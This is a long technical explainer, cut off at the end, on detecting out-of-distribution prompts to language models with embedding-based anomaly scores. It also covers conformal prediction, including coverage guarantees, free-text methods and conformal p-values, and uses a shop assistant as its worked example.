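# Conformal prediction and embedding-space anomaly detection for flagging out-of-distribution inputs to language models

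## What is an out-of-distribution input to a language model, and why flag it?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input to a language model is a text from a different source than the texts someone chose to represent normal use. An in-distribution input comes from the same source as those texts. OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart automatically, one input at a time, and usually without examples of the OOD inputs. Research on it in deep learning grew rapidly from around 2016, mostly with image classifiers, so some of the most careful arguments about it concern images rather than prompts.

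*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a customer asks an online shop's assistant for medical advice. The assistant is meant to track orders and handle returns, but it runs on a general-purpose language model that will answer anyway. The shop would rather refuse or pass the customer on before the model writes anything, because an answer may be unreliable and uses computing time on a request the shop never meant to support.

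Models differ in how unreliable they are on out-of-distribution inputs. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested two medical models on questions outside their specialties. Both were fine-tuned (trained further on specialist text) from the older Llama 2. MentaLLaMA, a model for mental-health analysis, related most of its answers to mental health whatever the question, while EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye care, mostly made things up. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even very large models encounter rare cases and unfamiliar domains in open use, and can be confidently wrong there. A strong general model might answer a question about a rash well, but the shop would still not want its order-tracking assistant to do so. The assistant's limited job is therefore a better reason to flag that prompt than any gap in the model's knowledge.

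### Score and threshold

A detector needs a way to compare texts, and most of the methods covered here use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. It can come from a separate embedding model or from the language model itself. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for one token at one layer are called a hidden state. Li, Wang and colleagues use the hidden state of the prompt's last token as the embedding, since it depends on all the tokens before it.

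Many older detectors instead score an input by a classifier's confidence in its own labels. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that this approach does not carry over directly to models that generate text, because they typically have no such set of labels.

The detector computes an anomaly score from the prompt's embedding, with higher scores for more unusual prompts. A simple score is the distance to the nearest prompt in a reference set of in-distribution examples. The detector flags the prompt if its score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator needs a separate set of in-distribution examples, called the calibration set. Conformal methods use the scores of these examples to set a threshold that bounds the rate of false alarms.

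The two sets have to be separate. With a nearest-neighbour score, every prompt in the reference set is at distance zero from itself, so the reference prompts look more ordinary than any new prompt could, and a threshold based on them would flag nearly every new prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues use 70% of their in-distribution data to build the score, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing.

The shop's system can do all this before it generates an answer. It computes the prompt's embedding, scores it and checks the score against the threshold, then answers the prompt only if it isn't flagged.

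### The distribution is a choice

In older work, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input usually meant one unlike the model's training data. That test is nearly useless for a general language model. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, point out that training on broad, web-scale text has blurred the line between inputs inside and outside the training distribution. A shop also cannot draw a clean sample of that text to use as a reference, and if it could, the sample would almost certainly contain medical questions as well as parcel queries.

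The operator therefore chooses the reference distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task so that what counts as the distribution depends on the application. For Shaheen and Mendelson, it is the scope of an agent, meaning the requests that one specialised component of a larger system should handle. For the medical models, it is the fine-tuning domain. A safety filter might use prompts that people have judged acceptable.

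Gupta and colleagues show that whether an input is OOD depends on the model. They treated a set of eye-care questions as in-distribution for EYE-LLaMA and as OOD for MentaLLaMA, and did the reverse with a set of mental-health texts. When they used a general medical exam as OOD data for the eye-care model, they first had to remove the ophthalmology questions.

The choice also leaves some inputs hard to classify. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in-distribution, and that everything else needs a judgement. For the shop, gift cards might be a hard case. If its reference set is last month's conversations and nobody asked about gift cards then, a detector may flag the next question about them, even though the shop would be glad to help.

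### What a flag can mean

The shop's detector can give a high score for different reasons, and the score does not distinguish between them. The question about the rash is on a new topic. A request to track a parcel sent through another company is on topic but has a new intent, which the assistant does not support. Another customer wants to know where her order is, but writes in slang with half the letters missing, so only the wording is new. Someone else wants help getting a stolen card through the checkout. This is harmful content, though its topic and wording may be much like those of an ordinary payment query.

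Researchers call an OOD input "far" when its topic or task differs plainly from the reference and "near" when it is closely related. Near inputs are usually harder to catch. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, instead distinguish semantic shift from background shift. Semantic shift changes the features that matter for the task, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Background shift changes the other features, as when a model that judges the tone of film reviews is given book reviews, where "best" still signals praise but "book" replaces "movie". Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that ambiguity about what "OOD" means may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only for one kind.

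In the *SCOPE* experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues took a set of banking queries with 77 intents and defined the service's scope as 38 of them. They then tested queries with the other 39 intents, along with 500 paraphrases that kept a supported intent and changed only the words. One of their scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average of the reference data, relative to how much those data vary in each direction. With the threshold set on in-distribution queries, this score flagged 18% of the unsupported requests and all of the paraphrases. A bank that used this detector to enforce its scope would have rejected the paraphrased requests, which it supported, and accepted most of the unsupported ones. However, a single language model wrote all the paraphrases, so the distance may have reflected that model's style as much as rewording in general.

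### Measuring a detector on ten prompts

Suppose the shop tries a detector on ten prompts, five of each kind. The scores here are invented.

| Prompt | Kind | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | in-distribution | 0.10 |
| I want to return these shoes. | in-distribution | 0.20 |
| Track a parcel I sent with another company. | OOD | 0.25 |
| Has my refund gone out yet? | in-distribution | 0.30 |
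| The tracking page shows an error. | in-distribution | 0.40 |
| Are you hiring in the warehouse? | OOD | 0.60 |
| pkg says deliverd, nothing here?? | in-distribution | 0.70 |
| Summarise this news article. | OOD | 0.80 |
| Is this rash an allergy? | OOD | 0.90 |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes. | OOD | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags one of the five in-distribution prompts and four of the five OOD prompts. Its false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, is therefore 20%, and its detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that it flags, is 80%.

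FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. With only five OOD inputs, the threshold has to catch all five, so it must be below 0.25. Three of the five in-distribution prompts then score above it, which makes FPR@95 60%. Most of that 60% is due to one hard case, the prompt about the other company's parcel.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 5 OOD and 5 in-distribution prompts, which makes 25 pairs. The prompt about the other company's parcel scores higher in 2 of its 5 pairs, the warehouse question in 4, and the other three OOD prompts in all 5. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84.

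Readers comparing papers need to check how each one defines FPR@95. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found two conventions in use. Under the one not used above, the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. For the table above, that gives 40% instead of 60%, with the same detector and scores.

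AUROC measures only how well the scores rank prompts, but a service has to act on one prompt at a time. If the misspelt message about the missing parcel scored 0.97 and the other scores in the table stayed the same, the AUROC would fall to 0.72, still well above chance. But a shop that tolerates no false alarms on these five customers would then have to set its threshold at 0.97 or higher, and it would catch none of the out-of-distribution prompts.

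This also happened with real data in another test, where Li, Wang and colleagues used newsgroup posts as the in-distribution texts and sentence pairs from a logical-inference benchmark as the OOD ones. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.84, but its detection rate was 0.00 at the threshold set in advance on newsgroup posts. The sentence pairs scored higher than most posts, but not higher than the few highest-scoring posts, which determine where a cautious threshold is set.

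Benchmarks often hide the problem by picking a new threshold for each OOD dataset, which a deployed service cannot do. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested one image detector on three OOD datasets, using a single threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector missed 4% of the inputs in one dataset, 11% in another and 51% in the third, where its AUROC was still 0.90. They recommend setting the threshold on in-distribution data, or on OOD data not used in the final test.

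### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A model can respond correctly to an unusual prompt. Arora and colleagues trained text classifiers on one dataset of reviews or inference problems and tested them on another, in twelve combinations. Accuracy fell in nine of them, once from 90.1% to 67.5%, and rose in three. A classifier trained on short film reviews scored 94.4% on Yelp business reviews, slightly above its 93.8% on film reviews. Yet a score based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, separated the two kinds of review with an AUROC of 0.987. A detector using that score would have rejected inputs that the classifier labelled correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) offers a likely reason for similar results: Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues.

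Failing to flag familiar inputs that the model gets wrong may be a worse mistake. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers and counted how many of the classifiers' errors it would stop. Even when the OOD images showed new classes of object, the detector let through more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because those errors were on familiar images. They conclude that researchers should judge a detector by the wrong predictions it catches.

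Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more basic complaint, namely that these detectors are not built even for the job in their name. A distance score measures whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. Whether the input comes from a different source is another matter, and Bayes' rule shows the gap:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

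A detector built only from in-distribution (ID) examples can at best estimate p(x | ID), how common an input x is in normal use. The examples provide no information about p(x | OOD), how common x is among all other inputs, so the detector can't determine the ratio of the two.

Their experiments show two ways this goes wrong. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In other cases the features differed, but only in a few directions, and the distance also included many irrelevant directions that obscured the difference. Choosing the best directions with hindsight raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. However, the directions that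 helped on one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them beforehand.

The dog failure comes from narrow training, and the title of the paper's ICML version refers only to supervised classifiers (*Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*). A language model trained to predict text on nearly every subject should represent a rash differently from a refund, but broad training only partly solves the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested a large vision model trained on internet-scale data. On a hard near-OOD task, even a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, because the model's features for the two kinds of image still overlapped. The banking paraphrases seem to show the same problem of irrelevant directions, with wording in place of background detail.

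The best reply to this objection is that a flag can enforce a declared scope, and for requests outside that scope it hardly matters that the model might have answered well. Guérin and colleagues grant that when an image belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, every flag is correct, since the classifier cannot be right. A medical question to the shop's assistant is in much the same position, because the shop has decided that no answer from this assistant is acceptable, however accurate. The objection still applies to flags on reworded but supported requests, and to anyone who takes an unflagged prompt as a sign that the answer will be right. A scope detector will not flag an ordinary delivery question just because the assistant answers it with the wrong date.

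An operator can also supply some of the missing information by collecting examples of inputs it expects to turn away. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this helps only when later OOD inputs resemble the examples. The *SCOPE* results are consistent with this. Li, Wang and colleagues fitted a score using sample OOD questions. It caught an average of 40% of the inference sentence pairs that the Mahalanobis distance missed completely, though results varied widely between runs. It caught 4% of the unsupported banking intents, while the plain distance caught 18%.

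## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage for a model's outputs?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, and the method makes the set large enough that its coverage, the probability that it contains a correct answer, is at least one minus the error rate. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The shop's threshold on prompts uses the same theory, but the argument is easiest to follow in its original setting, where the examples are questions with known answers.

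The original method required refitting the model for every candidate answer to every new input, which is infeasible for a large language model. Split conformal prediction, a variant from 2002, keeps the trained model fixed and uses a separate calibration set instead.

### From scores to a set of answers

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, describes the split procedure for a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Let a be the error rate the user will accept, and n the number of calibration examples.

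1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse answer y fits input x. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new input, score every possible answer and put those with a score of at most q into the prediction set.

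If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the set must include every possible answer. With 99 calibration examples, this happens for any error rate below 1%.

### Why the threshold works

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't required. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

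The n calibration scores and the score of the new input's correct answer make n + 1 scores, which we assume are all different. Every order of these scores is equally probable, so the new score has each rank, from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest), with probability 1/(n + 1). Its rank is therefore k or lower with probability k/(n + 1).

A rank of k or lower means that fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new score. In that case the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold q, and step 4 puts the correct answer into the set. If the rank is higher than k, the correct answer stays out. Therefore

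P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − a.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so coverage lies between 1 − a and 1 − a + 1/(n + 1). If scores are tied, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound can fail.

The "+ 1" in the formula for k matters most for small calibration sets. With ten examples and a target of 90%, the formula gives k = 10, and a new example falls at or below the tenth smallest score with probability 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", k would be 9. Nine of the ten calibration examples fall at or below the ninth smallest score, but a new example does so with probability only 9/11, or 82%.

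The proof does not depend on how good the model is. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but on a question with four options they would contain 3.6 options on average and would be useless. A better model or a better score makes the sets smaller at the same coverage. The score has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration examples, otherwise those examples would no longer be interchangeable with a new one. This is why the shop's reference set and calibration set had to be separate.

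### A multiple-choice example

Suppose the shop uses a language model to sort its messages. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether each message concerns a delivery, a return, a payment or an account. Staff have recorded the right answer for 99 past messages, and the shop accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, an answer enters the set when its score is at most 0.85, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15. The table shows invented probabilities for two new messages.

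| Answer | "Where is my parcel?" | "I was charged for the shoes I sent back." |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Return | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Payment | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Account | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The model's confidence is high for the parcel message, so the prediction set contains only "delivery". The set for the message about the shoes contains both "return" and "payment" because the model's confidence is lower. The shop can send the parcel message straight to the delivery team and have a person review the other message. Campos and colleagues describe a robot planner that works similarly. A language model proposes several next actions, and the robot asks a human for help unless the prediction set contains exactly one.

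The 90% is an average over all messages and over random draws of the calibration set, so the threshold from any one calibration set may give somewhat higher or lower coverage. It isn't the probability that "delivery" is right for this customer. If nine-tenths of the messages were about parcels, coverage could be 98% on those and 18% on everything else, and the average would still be 90%. Campos and colleagues note that coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual input without further assumptions. The shop could guarantee coverage within each topic by computing a separate threshold from the calibration messages about that topic, but it would need enough labelled messages on all of them. The survey gives about 1,000 examples as a reasonable size for a calibration set in most uses.

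### Free text: sampling until the set is good enough

Step 4 scores every possible answer, but when the model writes free text, there are too many possible answers to list, and many differently worded ones may be correct. Applying the method to one token at a time doesn't solve this, because each token depends on those before it, which breaks exchangeability. A set that contains the right next token also doesn't guarantee anything about the whole answer.

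*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the prediction set by sampling responses from the model. The procedure adds each response to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it closely resembles one already there. It then computes a confidence score for the whole set, and stops once that score is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of samples. The calibration data jointly determine the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence.

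The number of samples needed depends on how often the model gives an acceptable response. Suppose each response independently had a 50% chance of being acceptable. Four samples would then include an acceptable one 94% of the time, which is enough for a 10% error rate. If the chance were only 10%, reaching that error rate would take 22 samples, more than the maximum of 20 that Quach and colleagues allowed. In practice nobody knows these chances, and they vary from prompt to prompt, so the stopping rule has to be calibrated on real prompts.

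Calibration needs a rule for each prompt that decides whether a response is acceptable, for example by comparing it with a human's answer. The procedure tries many combinations of the three thresholds and counts how many calibration prompts have no acceptable response in the set under each one. It then tests whether a combination with too high a true error rate could have produced so few failures by chance. Suppose there are 100 calibration prompts and the tolerated error rate is 20%. A combination with a true error rate of 20% would fail on 13 or fewer prompts about 4.7% of the time, so a combination with 13 failures would pass a single test at the 5% level. One with 14 failures would not, because 14 or fewer would occur 8.0% of the time. Because the procedure tests many combinations, it also applies a correction to keep the probability of accepting any whose true error rate exceeds the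 tolerated rate below a chosen level δ. If no combination passes, the procedure returns no setting.

The resulting guarantee has two levels:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable response | calibration data) ≥ 1 − a ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead to thresholds that produce a response set containing at least one acceptable response for at least 80% of new prompts. This is stricter than the guarantee of ordinary split conformal prediction, which averages over calibration sets. However, the user still has to find the acceptable response in the set, so Quach and colleagues add a separately calibrated step that picks out individual sentences. Its guarantee has the same form, but requires every selected sentence to be correct.

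The method was tested on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models that are now several generations old. The average error rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. In all these tests, an output counted as acceptable if it passed an automatic check, so the guarantee is only as meaningful as that check. An X-ray report, for example, passed if a second model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report.

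### Free text: removing claims until the rest are right

A user who wants a single answer rather than a set can get one by accepting a vaguer answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats an answer as correct if some reference, such as an encyclopedia article, implies it. For example, the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, implies that he was born in Kentucky. Each answer therefore stands for the set of all statements that imply it, and a vaguer answer stands for a larger set. The answer is correct exactly when its set contains the reference, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the answer. The method never has to list the set's members.

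Their system makes an answer vaguer by deleting claims. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. The best-performing confidence score came from having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported each claim. The system deleted the claims that scored too low, and GPT-4 merged the rest back into prose.

The threshold comes from calibration answers whose claims people have checked. Suppose one answer has true claims with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, a false one with 0.6 and another true one with 0.3. To remove the false claim, the system has to delete every claim with confidence 0.6 or lower, including the true one at 0.3. The answer's score is therefore 0.6, the highest confidence among its false claims. With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. By the same rank argument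 as before, a new answer's score falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%, and in that case the system deletes every false claim.

The exact guarantee is

P(the reference supports every remaining claim) ≥ 1 − a.

This standard is demanding because a single false claim in a long biography counts as a failure. But an answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the standard can also be met trivially. One of GPT-4's biographies, of a Colombian high jumper, was left with only an admission of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine. The guarantee also assumes that the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim, and GPT-4 did the merging here.

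Mohri and Hashimoto tested the system on 50 questions from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand, because they had found many errors in earlier crowdsourced labels. About a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies contained no false claims. The system raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about a tenth of the claims. A current model's answers would probably be correct more often than GPT-4's before filtering, so the system would remove a different amount of text, but the calibration steps would be the same.

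Deleting claims one at a time works better for a biography than for a proof, where steps depend on one another. In one of the mathematics problems, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i, the square root of −1, and got one of them wrong. The system deleted that step and left a correct partial solution for the user to finish. In a longer derivation, however, it might delete a step that later ones rely on, leaving true statements that no longer follow from one another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee so that the remaining claims have to be coherent as well as factual, using a graph of the dependencies between claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method requires the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

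Another weakness is that the 90% is again an average. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that if the calibration set mixes several tasks or groups of users, the share of correct answers for any one of them may differ considerably from the target. *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) also filters claims but aims for guarantees that hold across different kinds of prompt. Its method can lower the promised probability for a prompt when the usual level would delete too much of the answer, so the user gets a longer answer with a weaker guarantee.

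*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a family of output distributions instead of filtering finished answers, so the control applies to what the model generates.

### Scoring responses without labels

All the calibration sets described so far need a person or an automatic check to decide which answers are right. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids these labels by measuring how well a response agrees with other responses to the same question. Its method is also the first described here that uses embeddings, which it computes from the model's responses rather than from the prompts.

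The method scales each embedding to length 1 and compares it with every embedding in the group, including itself, by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement of response i in a group of m responses is

e(i) = √(sum over j of cos²θᵢⱼ),

which lies between 1 and √m. Its atypicality score is 1 − e(i)/√m. Take four responses, three of them identical and one unrelated to the rest. Each of the three has an agreement of √3 and a score of 0.13, while the odd one out has an agreement of 1 and a score of 0.5.

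The method treats the responses to each past question as a batch and scores each response against the others in its batch. It then pools the scores from all the batches to set a threshold. A version that resamples the scores within each batch makes the threshold more stable. If the batches are exchangeable, a new response falls within the accepted region with probability at least 1 − a.

That guarantee concerns whether a response is typical, not whether it is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, that answer gets a low score because it is typical, and the correct answer looks atypical.

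In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the responses that the filter kept were closer to the reference answers than those it rejected, on every dataset they tried. However, they had deliberately mixed noisy outliers into the responses, which weakens this evidence because such a score should catch unrelated text most easily. Coverage also fell below the target in some cases, such as on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, where it was 88.98% against a target of 95%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to small groups of very similar responses, whose scores were nearly tied. But ties can only raise coverage in the plain split method, so differences between the batches may have contributed too.

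A second procedure in the same paper does connect the score to factual accuracy. It uses past batches with reference answers to choose how strict the filter should be. For each past batch, it finds the lowest strictness at which the filter achieves a stated improvement, such as making the worst error among the kept responses less severe than the worst among the rejected ones. It then takes the ⌈(1 − a)(J + 1)⌉-th smallest of these values, where J is the number of past batches. By the rank argument, the improvement holds for a new batch with probability at least 1 − a. The shop would need reference answers to set up the filter, but no labels to run it. It would learn only that the kept responses were better as a group than the rejected ones, and every kept response could still be wrong.

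### Why coverage does not flag unfamiliar prompts

Suppose the customer with the rash writes to the shop whose model sorts messages into four topics. None of the topics fits, but the model still has to divide its probability among them. It might put 0.93 on "return", perhaps because many past messages about skin were complaints about a cream. The prediction set would then be "return" alone, which looks just like the set for an easy parcel question. The set could never be empty, because the most probable of four topics always has a probability of at least 0.25, and the threshold admits any topic with a probability of 0.15 or more.

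The guarantee does not apply to the question about the rash, because the proof requires the new message to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration messages. The question comes from a different source, so its score need not be equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks. Coverage on such prompts could be anything, including zero. Quach and colleagues state that their method assumes calibration prompts and new prompts are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails if the distribution shifts between the two, or if each prompt in a conversation depends on the one before.

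Adding a few medical questions to the calibration set would not help much. If medical questions made up 1% of the traffic, the model could get them all wrong and the shop would still be well within its 10% error rate.

Unfamiliar prompts sometimes produce large sets, but a large set is also the proper response to a familiar message that is ambiguous, like the one about the shoes. A shop that rejected every prompt with a large set would turn away customers it wants to serve. Small sets are no more reliable as a sign that a prompt is familiar. Quach and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' probabilities were too high even for wrong answers, and others in which training models to follow human preferences made this worse. Agreement between responses can also mislead. MentaLLaMA, for instance, might answer a question about eyes with several responses about mental health that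 agree with one another. A coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often a given model is confidently wrong on unfamiliar prompts, so that has to be measured.

The free-text methods also can't be used to refuse a request before the model answers it, because they work on generated answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score requires the original answer and five more, and Quach and colleagues' procedure may generate up to 20 answers.

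Density-based conformal prediction, a variant described in Campos and colleagues' survey, comes closer to detecting unusual inputs. It scores each answer by the probability of the input given that answer, rather than the usual probability of the answer given the input. This score is low for every answer when the input resembles none of the calibration examples, so the prediction set can be empty. In a test on classifying texts as positive or negative, the set contained both labels for a noisy example and neither label for outliers. The method can separate the two cases because its score, unlike the model's confidence in its answers, measures how unusual the input is.

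## How does a conformal threshold limit false alarms on inputs?

Conformal prediction can also limit how often a detector flags familiar prompts. The rank argument behind the coverage guarantee works for any score fixed in advance, including an anomaly score that depends only on the prompt. With such a score, the calibration set needs no correct answers. The shop collects ordinary prompts, scores them, and compares each new prompt's score with theirs.

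The comparison gives a conformal p-value. With n calibration prompts,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the shop has 999 calibration prompts, and four of them score at least as high as the question about the rash. The question's p-value is then 5/1000, or 0.005. The shop picks a target false-alarm rate ε and flags a prompt when its p-value is at most ε. It would flag this question at a target of 1% but not at 0.1%.

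Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed this use of conformal prediction, and Gupta and colleagues built their detector for the medical models on it. The original version, conformal anomaly detection (2011), recomputed the scores of all the known examples whenever a new input arrived. Inductive conformal anomaly detection (2015) avoids this recomputation by using a separate calibration set, as split conformal prediction does. In *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), Kaur, Padhi and colleagues use the same p-value to label each step of an AI agent's task as a success or a failure.

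### What the bound covers

Without ties, the p-value is the new score's rank from the top divided by n + 1. The rank argument used for coverage therefore gives, for an in-distribution prompt,

P(p ≤ ε) ≤ ε.

Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make false alarms rarer.

The shop doesn't need to compute a p-value for each prompt. With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, it flags a prompt if the p-value is at most 10/1000, which means that no more than nine calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one. This happens exactly when the new score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score, so the shop can store that one number as its threshold.

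With n calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new prompt scores higher than all of them. A false-alarm target of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 calibration prompts. With 500, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.2%, so a detector with a 0.1% target could not flag any prompt, however unusual.

The bound limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection, which depends on how well the score separates unsupported requests from ordinary ones. As with coverage, even random scores would meet a 5% false-alarm target, but the detector would then flag only 5% of medical questions. If unsupported requests tended to score lower than ordinary ones, it would catch even fewer.

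A p-value of 0.005 for the question about the rash means that about 0.5% of ordinary requests would score this high. It does not mean that the question has a 0.5% chance of being an ordinary request. As the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule showed, in-distribution examples alone cannot determine that chance.

### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

Like the coverage level, the 5% is an average over calibration sets, but the shop will draw only one set and use the resulting threshold for months. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring prompts, the threshold will be too low and the detector will flag too many customers until the threshold is replaced.

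*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the realised false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the detector flags any prompt that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. The realised rate is the share of all ordinary traffic above that score. If the prompts are independent and their scores have a continuous distribution, this share has the same distribution as the 50th smallest of 1,000 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That is a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 951, which has a mean of just under 5%. The realised rate lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for about 95% of calibration sets, and is above 5% for nearly half of them.

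In general, the parameters are ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nε), so it depends on the number of calibration prompts expected above the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, a 5% target leaves about 50 above the threshold, and the rate typically varies by about 14% of its value. A 1% target leaves about 10, and the rate varies by about 32%. The shop would need five times as many calibration prompts to get the same relative precision at 1% as at 5%. Even with 1,600, the realised rate for a 1% target exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets.

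In one comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, which used smaller calibration sets, measured false-alarm rates on five in-distribution datasets ranged from 1.1% to 8.6% at a target of 5%. Chance variation in the test sets probably also explains part of that range.

### A correction for an unlucky calibration set

Bates and colleagues also give a correction that makes the p-values valid for most individual calibration sets. The operator chooses a small probability δ of getting a set for which the guarantee fails. The corrected p-value p′ then satisfies

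P( P(p′ ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the inner probability is for a new in-distribution prompt. With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets give a detector whose false-alarm rate is within the target, whatever target the operator picks, even after looking at the scores.

The correction replaces each possible p-value with a larger one. If the detector flags prompts with a p-value of at most i/(n + 1), its realised false-alarm rate behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. The method finds limits b₁ to bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is below bᵢ for every i at once. It then reports bᵢ instead of i/(n + 1).

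The simplest way to choose the limits is to add the same amount to every p-value. With n = 1000 and δ = 0.1, that amount would be about 0.039, so the detector could never flag anything at a 1% target. Bates and colleagues instead use limits based on the generalised Simes inequality, which are tight for small p-values and loose for large ones that would never lead to a flag anyway. These limits raise the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. A Monte Carlo version tightens the limits for moderately small p-values, and takes a few seconds on a personal computer for up to 10,000 calibration prompts.

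With the Simes limits, a prompt must score above the 33rd-highest calibration score, instead of the 50th-highest, to get a corrected p-value of at most 5%. The shop would flag fewer ordinary prompts but miss more unsupported requests.

An operator who will use only one target false-alarm rate can set a less conservative threshold by calculating it directly from the Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration prompts, a threshold at the 41st-highest score keeps the realised false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Both methods assume that the calibration prompts are independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

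### Flagging prompts in a batch

Suppose the shop reviews a day's 1,000 prompts together. If all of them are ordinary, a 1% threshold still produces about ten flags, so an operator who finds twelve flags may be looking mostly at false alarms. For this kind of review, it is often more useful to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. The share counts as zero when no prompts are flagged.

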